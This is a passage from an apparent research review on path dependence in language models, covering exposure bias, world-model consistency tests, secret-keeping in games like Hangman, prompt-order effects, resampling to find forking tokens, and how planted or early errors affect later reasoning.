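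*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian inference, and measures how much the deviations reduce predictive accuracy. After 256 binary examples, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were worse than the ideal Bayesian ones by 0.020 bits each, and the 14B model's by 0.011 bits. (The outcome of a fair coin flip carries one bit.) Training can make sensitivity to order very small. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), a model trained specifically for Bayesian prediction gave almost the same predictions when the researchers shuffled its examples.

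These findings are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. An extra loss of 0.02 bits per prediction is tiny, but over 100 predictions it would add up to 2 bits, enough to make a typical Bayesian sequence about four times less likely under the model than under Bayes' rule. Chlon and colleagues also scored predictions made from examples they supplied, while Falck and colleagues let the models continue from their own samples, where small deviations can affect later predictions. Bayes' rule is therefore probably a better guide to how one more observation changes the next prediction than to where a long generated sequence ends up.

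### Exposure bias

A real model might drift partly because it learned from other people's text and then has to continue its own. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) points out that in ordinary training, the model predicts each word from the correct previous words, even when it would have written different ones. When it generates text, an early mistake can leave it with text unlike any it saw in training, which makes further mistakes more likely. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this problem exposure bias.

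Exposure bias and self-delusion have different causes. A perfect predictor has no exposure bias when it writes alone, because its own text is statistically the same as its training data. It would still show self-delusion by predicting a prize in whichever box it opened, because it treats its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize is.

Researchers disagreed about how serious the problem was. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the resulting loss of quality was limited, that it did not grow with the length of the preceding text, and that models could recover from flawed text. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues found that errors do accumulate and that perplexity, a standard measure of prediction quality, does not reflect this.

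### Training on a model's own output

Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly replaces some of the correct previous words with the model's own predictions, more often as training goes on. On an image captioning task, it raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the model only its own words from the start of training reduced the score to 11.2. Substituting random words from the vocabulary gave 29.2, so part of the benefit came from practice with flawed input.

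Ranzato and colleagues objected that scheduled sampling keeps the same target whatever the model has written. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", it is trained to write "walk" again. They instead let the model write whole sentences and rewarded it according to their quality, an early use of reinforcement learning for text generation. *GRAFT* (2026) places current reinforcement learning methods in the same tradition.

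Another solution is to adapt the training target to the mistake. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies this to a system that searches for several documents in sequence, where a wrong document remains in the query for all later searches. The system trains on its own searches. Because the researchers know the full set of correct documents, they can tell it what to look for next even after it retrieves a wrong one.

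Training on its own output can also reduce a model's self-delusion. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on records of players opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same and five were random, but the players knew all of them. The model learned to predict success once the last five switches were set, even when it had set them itself without having the code. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, labelled as successes or failures. The gap between its predicted and actual chances of success, measured as a divergence between the two distributions, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still didn't have the code.

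A model that makes mistakes in long calculations benefits most from learning how to respond to them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model trained only on correct histories never learns to recover. Training on errors followed by corrections adds a third kind of author to the existing two, one who makes mistakes and then fixes them. An error then makes a correction more likely, as well as another error. Reasoning before answering also reduces self-conditioning in experiments where researchers plant errors in a model's history.

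Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, created training texts of this kind for small models that learn from a larger "teacher". The small model writes a solution until the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step. The teacher goes back to the last sound step and continues the solution. The training text keeps the small model's faulty steps, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction. This improved performance on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average.

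The researchers had the teacher go back because they found that the teacher also gave poor guidance when it continued from the small model's flawed text. As evidence, they report that the longer the texts grew, the more the teacher's predictions after the small model's text differed from its predictions after its own text. This difference could also grow between two sound solutions that took different routes, so the measurement doesn't show how much of it was due to errors.

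## Tests in which the correct state is known

How much a model's earlier text should affect what comes next is hard to judge in open-ended writing, but easier in board games. In Othello, the legal moves depend only on the current board and whose turn it is. If two openings lead to the same board with the same player to move, a model that treats different moves as legal after each opening is making a mistake.

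*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different states, and the model's predictions should reflect which continuations are legal in one state but not in the other. A compression error is unwanted path dependence, whereas a distinction error means the model fails to use history that matters.

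### A board with two columns

Suppose two players take turns dropping disks into a grid of two columns, each with room for two disks, until the grid is full. A move is L or R, for the left or right column, and it is legal if that column has room. The state is the number of disks in each column.

The openings LR and RL both leave one disk in each column. From there, the remaining moves can be LR or RL. A model makes a compression error if it allows both continuations after one opening but only one continuation after the other opening.

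The openings L and R lead to different states, but the same next moves are legal after both because each column still has room. Testing whether a model has confused the two states therefore requires a sequence of two moves. LL is legal after R but not after L, where it would put a third disk in a column that holds only two. A model that allows LL after both openings has made a distinction error.

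Passing only one of the tests is easy. A model that ignores the board and always gives L and R equal probability makes no compression errors, because it treats all histories alike, but it fails to distinguish any two states. Its next-move accuracy would also be high on a tall board. Vafa and colleagues calculate that a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states when the board has seven columns of 1,000 disks each.

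### Taxi routes and Othello

For a larger test, the researchers converted taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences that give the start, the destination and a compass direction for each move. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random variations that imitate traffic, and random walks. They also tested two existing Othello models, one trained on tournament games and one on synthetic games.

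To test compression on the map, they picked an intersection and a destination and generated two random routes of equal length to that intersection. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, then checked whether the model gave every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other route. A single move below 1% counted as a failure.

| Training data | Compression: pairs passed | Distinction: true differences detected |
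|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 10% | 20% |
| Taxi, varied shortest paths | 5% | 24% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, tournament games | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 98% | 100% |

All three taxi models still ranked a legal move first almost 100% of the time. The errors appeared only over longer stretches. When Vafa and colleagues compared continuations only one move long, the random-walk model passed every compression test.

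Models with low scores were also more fragile. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its moves replaced.

The high score for synthetic Othello shows that transformers can learn to make predictions that don't depend on the route to a state. Training on random walks and synthetic games probably helps because they reach the same state in many different ways. The tournament model's score of zero is harder to interpret because that model learned to predict the moves players made, and players with different habits may reach the same board by different routes. Accurate predictions of tournament play could then depend on the route, even though the legal moves are the same.

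### What a failed compression test means

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi models had incoherent maps of Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the random-walk model. They tested 146 pairs of routes and recovered the taxi's correct current intersection from the network's internal activity after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test.

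The model failed more often on long continuations. Beckmann and colleagues kept the same pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The share of pairs that passed fell from 98% when the destination was one to four moves away to 17% when it was more than 60 moves away, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The farthest continuations had a median length of 85 moves, so a typical pair had to clear the 1% threshold about 2,500 times in a row.

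A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost track of the correct position. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the network's signal for that position, the score rose only from 52% to 69%. A failed test is still evidence of path dependence, because some move had a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other.

General unreliability doesn't seem to explain the rest. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes smaller models trained on six passes through the random walks instead of one. When Beckmann and colleagues tested one of these models, it went off the map on 3.3% of rides, compared with 8.5% for the original, but its compression score was also 52%.

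The original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections from these networks' activity, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk model. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a new training objective improved compression on the shortest-path data.

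General-purpose language models did poorly on a version of the test in 2024. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seatings the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it judged up to five further statements consistently in only 21% of cases. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 53%.

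Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Its two judgements of one statement then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. All five pairs agree with probability 0.82⁵, or about 37%, so the model would score 37% even if the two sets of clues were identical. Separating path dependence from noise requires a baseline in which the model gets the same clues twice.

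### Hangman

In Hangman, the host chooses a word, shows a blank for each letter, and must answer every guess according to that word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this when the word isn't in their context.

After four turns of play, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. A consistent host confirms the revealed word, rejects the other four, and hasn't given the word away earlier. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness while a simulated medical resident asked about symptoms.

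The researchers ran 50 games per setting with four open models. In the basic setting they deleted the model's reasoning after each turn. In another they kept it in the context, hidden from the player. In a third, the software had the model update a private note after every turn and inserted the note into the next prompt. The table gives the percentage of consistent games.

| Model | Hangman: public text only | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private note | Illness: public text only | Illness: reasoning kept | Illness: private note |
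|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning, but they had to contain the right information. Four existing memory systems that store and search the conversation scored between 0% and 14% on Hangman because they retrieved old guesses and rules but not the secret word. Private notes didn't help much when Qwen3 32B played the patient, because it often named the illness in its public replies.

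### Secrets that were kept, deleted or never written

When the software keeps the reasoning in the context, the secret is part of the state, like any other text.

When the software deletes the reasoning, the model continues from a context that does not contain the secret. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3, whose interface shows a summary of its reasoning. The model chose GALAXY and displayed six blanks. When they asked whether the word contained an A, the model's new reasoning gave the word as JUNGLE, and the model answered no. The six blanks still constrained the length of the word, but the context kept no other information about the original choice.

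A model might also never write the secret. The network may compute something about a suitable word while it produces the blanks. But the key-value cache holds only what can be recomputed from the text, so a random choice that never appears in the text isn't stored.

Baldelli and colleagues prove a related limit on models that read only the public conversation. Suppose that conversation fits both GALAXY and JUNGLE as the secret word, and the player asks whether the word contains the letter A. The correct answer is yes if the host chose GALAXY and no if the host chose JUNGLE. The model has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so it can't be reliably right in both.

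The proof applies only to a host that could have chosen either word. A host that always chose *planet* could play perfectly from the public conversation alone, because it could work out the same word again each turn. More generally, a model could keep a secret it never wrote down if the text so far always led it to the same one. *Planet* was the word GPT-OSS 120B revealed most often, but when the model had only the public text, its answers were consistent in just 12% of Hangman games.

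Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models from 2024 and 2025 could keep a number in mind without writing it down. In each conversation, the model said that it had thought of a number from 1 to 10, and the researchers asked whether it was a particular number. If a model had a single number in mind and answered honestly, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten possible questions would add up to 1. For 11 models, the total was close to zero.

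A total near zero shows that the answers don't follow from one chosen number, but the network may still have computed something about a number. It might favour 7, for example, and still assign "no" a higher probability than "yes" when asked about 7, because most guesses in such games are wrong. A total of 1 doesn't prove that there is a secret number either, because a model that said yes to every number a tenth of the time would also reach it.

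Models can contradict themselves even when they are told the secret. In another of the researchers' games, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to 21% when the researchers named the object at every step, and to 27.5% when they also supplied correct rankings of the objects by size, weight and so on. Forgetting the object therefore can't be the main reason for these failures. As with the taxi model, finding out what a network computed requires examining its internals.

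### The same information in a different order

Reordering the facts in a prompt is a simple compression test, as long as the order doesn't change their meaning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues that reported performance drops of over 30% when premises weren't in the order in which a proof uses them. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score on one kind of inference from 0% to about 80% but made GPT-4 Turbo worse.

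Newer models can do much better if they reason before answering. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about lines of 4 to 1,024 people, then asked which of two people was in front. A second version of each problem shuffled the statements and reworded some of them, as in "Bob is behind Amy". Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79% of cases. With low reasoning effort it did so in 96%, and with high effort in 99.4%. The remaining differences combine the effects of order, wording and random sampling.

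Results were less stable with 2,048 people and high effort, where GPT-5.4 was right on 94% of the original problems but only 65% of the altered ones. Rewording could account for much of that gap. In tests on shorter lines, rewording all the statements lowered accuracy more than shuffling alone did, by 9 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 11 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

Jiang and Zhai also report that shuffling alone changed the average accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This is weak evidence about sensitivity to order, because the original statements were already in random order. A second random order should give any model about the same average, however much its individual answers change. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 70% on the original problems and 72% on the shuffled and reworded ones, but in a third of pairs it got only one of the two versions right.

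A model can give the same answer when its input is reordered, even if its internal state changes. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models chains of arithmetic rules in 50 orders. The more accurate models tended to represent the orders more distinctly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86. The weakest correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. Still, accurate models evidently don't need to discard the order of the rules.

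Order effects can be larger when a model weighs conflicting or uncertain evidence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measured effects of 42 and 27 percentage points in two 27-billion-parameter models. A sham intervention, used as a control, reduced them to 16 and 12 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on details of the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 consistently favoured earlier items, but this preference was more than five times as strong in some conditions as in others.

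*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) isolated the effect of position by moving one piece of evidence among nine neutral ones. In four models, the evidence changed the stated probability more when it came first. Written reasoning reduced this bias in Qwen3. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally less affected than other models by whether correct evidence came before or after conflicting evidence. Reasoning may help because it lets a model restate the evidence in a more useful order before it answers.

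Worked examples are a possible exception. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) put the same examples in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. On tasks that don't require reasoning, the variation stayed low with many examples. On reasoning tasks, where each example included its solution steps, the variation grew as the researchers added examples. The paper calls this path dependence, which fits in the sense that order affects accuracy while the examples and correct answers stay the same. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the paper tested only five orders per set.

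## Resampling from points inside a generated text

Resampling can test for path dependence in ordinary answers, whereas tests with Othello or Hangman rely on researchers knowing the correct state. A researcher stops a model partway through an answer, changes what comes next, and has the model finish it many times. If the final answers change, that point in the text mattered. These experiments have found single tokens that change the most likely answer, and wrong openings that models often fail to recover from.

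### How the method works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Generate an answer, known as the base path.
2. Stop at a chosen token and list the other tokens the model could have written there, with their probabilities.
3. Put each of these tokens in that place and generate many continuations.
4. Extract the final answer from every continuation and compare the results.

In an example with invented numbers, a farmer has 3 fields with 8 sheep in each and sells half the sheep. The model is asked how many are left, and the correct answer is 12. The model writes "The farmer has 3 fields, with 8 sheep in", and the next token is either "each" or "total". A few words later, the next token is either "so" or "and". The researcher generates 100 continuations from each option.

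| Choice | Token | Probability of the token | Continuations that end in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | each | 70% | 90 of 100 |
| First | total | 30% | 20 of 100 |
| Second (after "each") | so | 50% | 91 of 100 |
| Second (after "each") | and | 50% | 89 of 100 |

The first choice is a fork. The second probably isn't, because a difference of two in a hundred could easily be chance.

Before the first choice, the chance of a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.69, or 69%. Writing "each" raises it to 90%, and writing "total" lowers it to 20%. A fork resolves uncertainty about the answer. It doesn't make the model less accurate overall, because the average over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, always equals the chance before the choice. Any answer that starts out uncertain has to be settled somewhere in the text, and resampling can show whether this happens at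 a few tokens or gradually.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues introduced this test for individual tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They hypothesized that replacing one token with another likely token can greatly change the outcome. They considered only likely replacements because an unlikely word, such as "coconut" in a sentence about a hotel, would change almost any story.

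"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" tested a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions each. The model first generated an answer, called the base path. At every token of that answer, the study tried up to ten alternatives that had a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. Analysing one answer used about a million tokens and cost $2.

To find forks, the researchers measured how far the distribution of final answers at each token had moved from the distribution at the start. They then fitted straight lines to these distances and looked for sudden breaks, called change points. They counted an answer as having a change point if at least one break was nine times as probable as none under the statistical model.

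| Task | Answers with a change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% |
| Keeping track of a coin | 0% |

Some forks were at words that obviously matter. One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the base path had "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" changed the outcomes completely.

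Other forks were at punctuation. In a maths problem about electricity use, choosing an opening parenthesis instead of another likely token changed the most likely final answer from $504 to $3,528, both of which were wrong.

A model can be uncertain about a token that is not a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's". A method that selects tokens only by uncertainty would flag this choice, but resampling would show that the outcome is the same either way.

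Bigelow and Holtzman's team also estimated the chance that a run reaches the end of an answer without picking a token that greatly changes the outcome. For a question with two possible answers, their threshold for such a change was a shift of about 42 percentage points. The average chance was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Noise probably makes these figures too low, because every token that falsely appears to change the outcome this much reduces them. The paper's formula weights each sampled continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. Applied as written, the formula would let a few of the 30 continuations dominate the result.

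Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the apparent sensitivity is noise. If the true chance of an answer is 50%, an estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 30 continuations, 3.5 with 200, and 1.6 with 1,000. They used 200 continuations at each sampling point in answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The distributions became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp jumps remained. In 21 questions, more than 20 percentage points of probability moved between answers from one sampling point to the next.

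Most tokens therefore have little effect on the final answer, while a small number have a large effect. This evidence comes from short answers by two models with 8 billion parameters, so the results could differ for longer texts and larger models.

### Forks caused by rounding

Even at temperature zero, rounding can tip the choice between two nearly tied tokens. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on 12 hardware set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and the number of requests processed together. On one set-up, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote "have" instead.

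More than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to a set of 500 maths problems diverged across the set-ups with a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% with 32 bits. Its accuracy on the problems had a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point across set-ups, but this doesn't show how many answers changed, since changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 harder problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points. If a fair coin decided whether each answer was right, it would be 9.1. The estimate is rough because it comes from only twelve set-ups, but rounding alone seems to have caused about as much variation as random sampling could.

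Outputs from larger models also diverge. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

Rounding in the hardware can switch one token for another, which creates a natural version of the resampling experiment. The difficulty of the question can't explain the switch, and the replacement is always a token that the model was about equally likely to write.

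### Planning and computation

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled a model's written reasoning by whole sentences, which are easier to interpret than tokens. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult maths problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

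A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model before and after the sentence, make it answer immediately each time, and compare the answers. Sentences in which the model did calculations scored highest on this measure. But the measure misses the importance of plans, because even with a good plan, the model still has to do the calculations before it has the answer.

To measure a sentence's importance, Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning. They generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group they used only those whose new sentence had a different meaning, because a paraphrase would be a poor test of whether the original mattered. They defined the sentence's importance as the difference between the two groups' distributions of final answers.

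Sentences that made plans, expressed uncertainty or returned to an earlier step now scored higher than calculations. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, the calculation usually follows, and if someone removes a line, the model can write it again. But replacing the plan can lead the model to use a different method.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first calculated 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The share of continuations that ended correctly fell as the model continued with this approach, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of that sentence.

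The measure can also miss important sentences. If either of two sentences is enough on its own to lead the model to the answer, replacing just one has no effect. When the model almost always writes the same thing at a given point, the score depends on very few cases. If 95 of 100 new sentences repeat the original idea, only five are left for the comparison.

### Forks and decisions

Resampling measures how a token or sentence affects what a particular model writes next, at particular sampling settings. It doesn't show that the network made a decision at that point. Suppose a model is about to name a fruit, and its internal activity already favours both "apple" and "banana". It might write either "an" or "a" first. The article would be a fork because it largely determines which fruit comes next, but both fruits were already represented in the network's activity before it wrote the article.

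*Forking Paths* suggests that forks in unexpected places could mean that models settle their answers token by token instead of planning them. The fruit example shows that a model that plans ahead could have such forks too. Telling a model that plans from one that doesn't requires looking at or replacing the network's internal activity.

A replacement can have a large effect even if the model would rarely write it. If a token has a probability of 5% and always turns a right answer into a wrong one, it lowers overall accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to report a replacement's probability along with its effect. Some experiments insert text that the model might never write, which tests how the model responds to a mistake but not how often it makes one.

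### Changing the first step

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied early mistakes in competition maths. The researchers treated everything a model wrote before its first "Alternatively" as the first step, and asked the model to answer from that step alone. When this answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's final accuracy was on average 40 percentage points lower than when it was right. Hard problems could cause both a bad first step and a wrong final answer, but the gap was still 33 to 43 points within groups of problems of similar difficulty. The problems in each group weren't equally hard, however.

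The researchers then took a correct conclusion the model had written, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and gave the rest back to the model as the first step of its reasoning. In a second version, they also changed the answer where it appeared in the remaining text by adding or subtracting 1 or 10. The model continued from the word "Alternatively".

| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the altered version |
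|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

This shows that the inserted text caused the difference, but the "first step" was a nearly complete solution with a wrong number. The comparison also combines two effects, since the correct version helps the model and the altered version hurts it. Separating them would require measuring accuracy without any inserted text.

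A third experiment had that baseline and used mistakes that a model had actually made. Liao and colleagues collected 53 problems on which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had taken a wrong first step, and gave eight open reasoning models each problem with that step included. Seven of the models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, or two to six problems, compared with starting from the question alone. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost none. The researchers had kept only first steps from which the 7B model and a 14B model both failed to recover, so the set overstates how much a typical wrong first step would hurt those two models.

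The much larger drops in the second experiment may therefore reflect how readily small models accept a finished-looking solution more than the effect of ordinary early mistakes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Liao and colleagues mostly used open models because they couldn't insert text into the reasoning of commercial models through the available interfaces.

### Continuing from part of a wrong answer

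In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's chance of recovery changes as it continues from more of a wrong answer. They cut wrong answers at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of their length, and generated 32 continuations from each cut. They tested five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model, on 131 maths problems that every version solved on some attempts but not all.

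Accuracy fell as the opening got longer. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers chose runs that ended in failure. The chance of success in such a run has to fall from its starting value to zero by the end, even if no single token has much effect. The speed of the decline is more informative than the fact that it occurred, especially when the speed differs between models.

The researchers trained two of the versions in recovery. They took problems that the model solved in more than 120 of 128 attempts and found a rare wrong answer to each. For one version, they cut each wrong answer at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time. For the other, they cut it in the middle. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching the correct answer from the cut. The table shows accuracy from the start and after 30% of an answer.

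| Training | From the start | After 30% of a wrong answer | After 30% of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same easy problems, from the start | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Medium-difficulty problems, from the start | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Recovery, cut at even odds | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Recovery, cut in the middle | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

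Recovery training reduced the harm from wrong openings, but also the benefit of correct ones. The difference between a correct and a wrong opening was 32 percentage points in the original model, but 19 and 16 points in the two versions with recovery training. Besides gaining any ability to recognise mistakes, the models apparently learned to rely less on their earlier text in general. Each version continued from its own wrong answers, so part of the difference could also come from the kinds of mistakes it made.

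The training still raised average accuracy across five maths tests with no inserted text, from 40.6% to 44.5% in the version with cuts at even odds. Training on the same problems from the start raised it only to 40.7%. Training on the medium-difficulty problems raised it to 44.0% but made the model more sensitive to wrong openings, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better recovery from them.

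### Later solutions in the same text

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try another method. In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution with later ones in the same reasoning text. They tested five open models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When the first solution was wrong, later solutions corrected it in only about 1% to 8% of cases. In every combination of model and test, later solutions turned a correct answer into a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one.

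The published table leaves out cases where both the first and later solutions were correct, so readers can't use it to work out how likely a correct first solution was to be followed by an incorrect one. The low rate of correction also doesn't prove that the first solution misled the model, because the problems may have been hard. Testing this would require the model to attempt the same problems from scratch.

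The researchers also traced how errors lead to other errors. A language model labelled the mistakes in each text and judged which earlier mistake had probably caused each later one. These links formed trees, each with an original error at its root. When the researchers corrected only a later error, the original one kept producing new errors. When they corrected the original, new errors appeared much more slowly, even if it had already led to others. The correction results are stronger evidence than the trees because the researchers changed the text and observed what followed.

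Pointing out an error was less effective than correcting it. Jiang, Dong and colleagues inserted messages telling Qwen3-8B about mistakes from the first fifth of its reasoning. The model properly corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time while it was still on its first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later solutions. In 64.2% of those later cases it changed the wording but kept using the wrong result, and in 31.1% it didn't correct the mistake at all.

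## Planting errors in a model's history

A long task whose steps are all equally easy lets researchers separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the difficulty of the problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) uses such a task. The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones. When more of the invented answers were wrong, the model's next answer was less likely to be right, an effect called self-conditioning.

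### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The task requires no planning and no outside knowledge. Here are three turns, with two possible histories:

| Turn | Word | Number | Total, correct history | Total, error planted in turn 2 |
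|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 52 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −12 |

Sinha and colleagues define turn accuracy as the share of answers that correctly update the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The correct answer after the planted 52 is therefore −12, and one error doesn't make every later answer count as wrong.

The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, and turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up words or add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in keeping the total while doing both.

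### Separating length from errors

By turn 100, a model's context is long and usually contains many of its own mistakes. If the researchers make every earlier total correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. If they then compare histories of the same length with different shares of wrong totals, any further drop must come from the errors.

With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, while three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, even in these large models. The paper plots the accuracies without listing exact values.

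Larger models were therefore better at handling length, at least over 100 turns, but not errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including mistakes. This fits the argument that a predictor treats errors in a text as evidence of a careless author.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of input length without any earlier answers in the context, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put filler between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. When the filler brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

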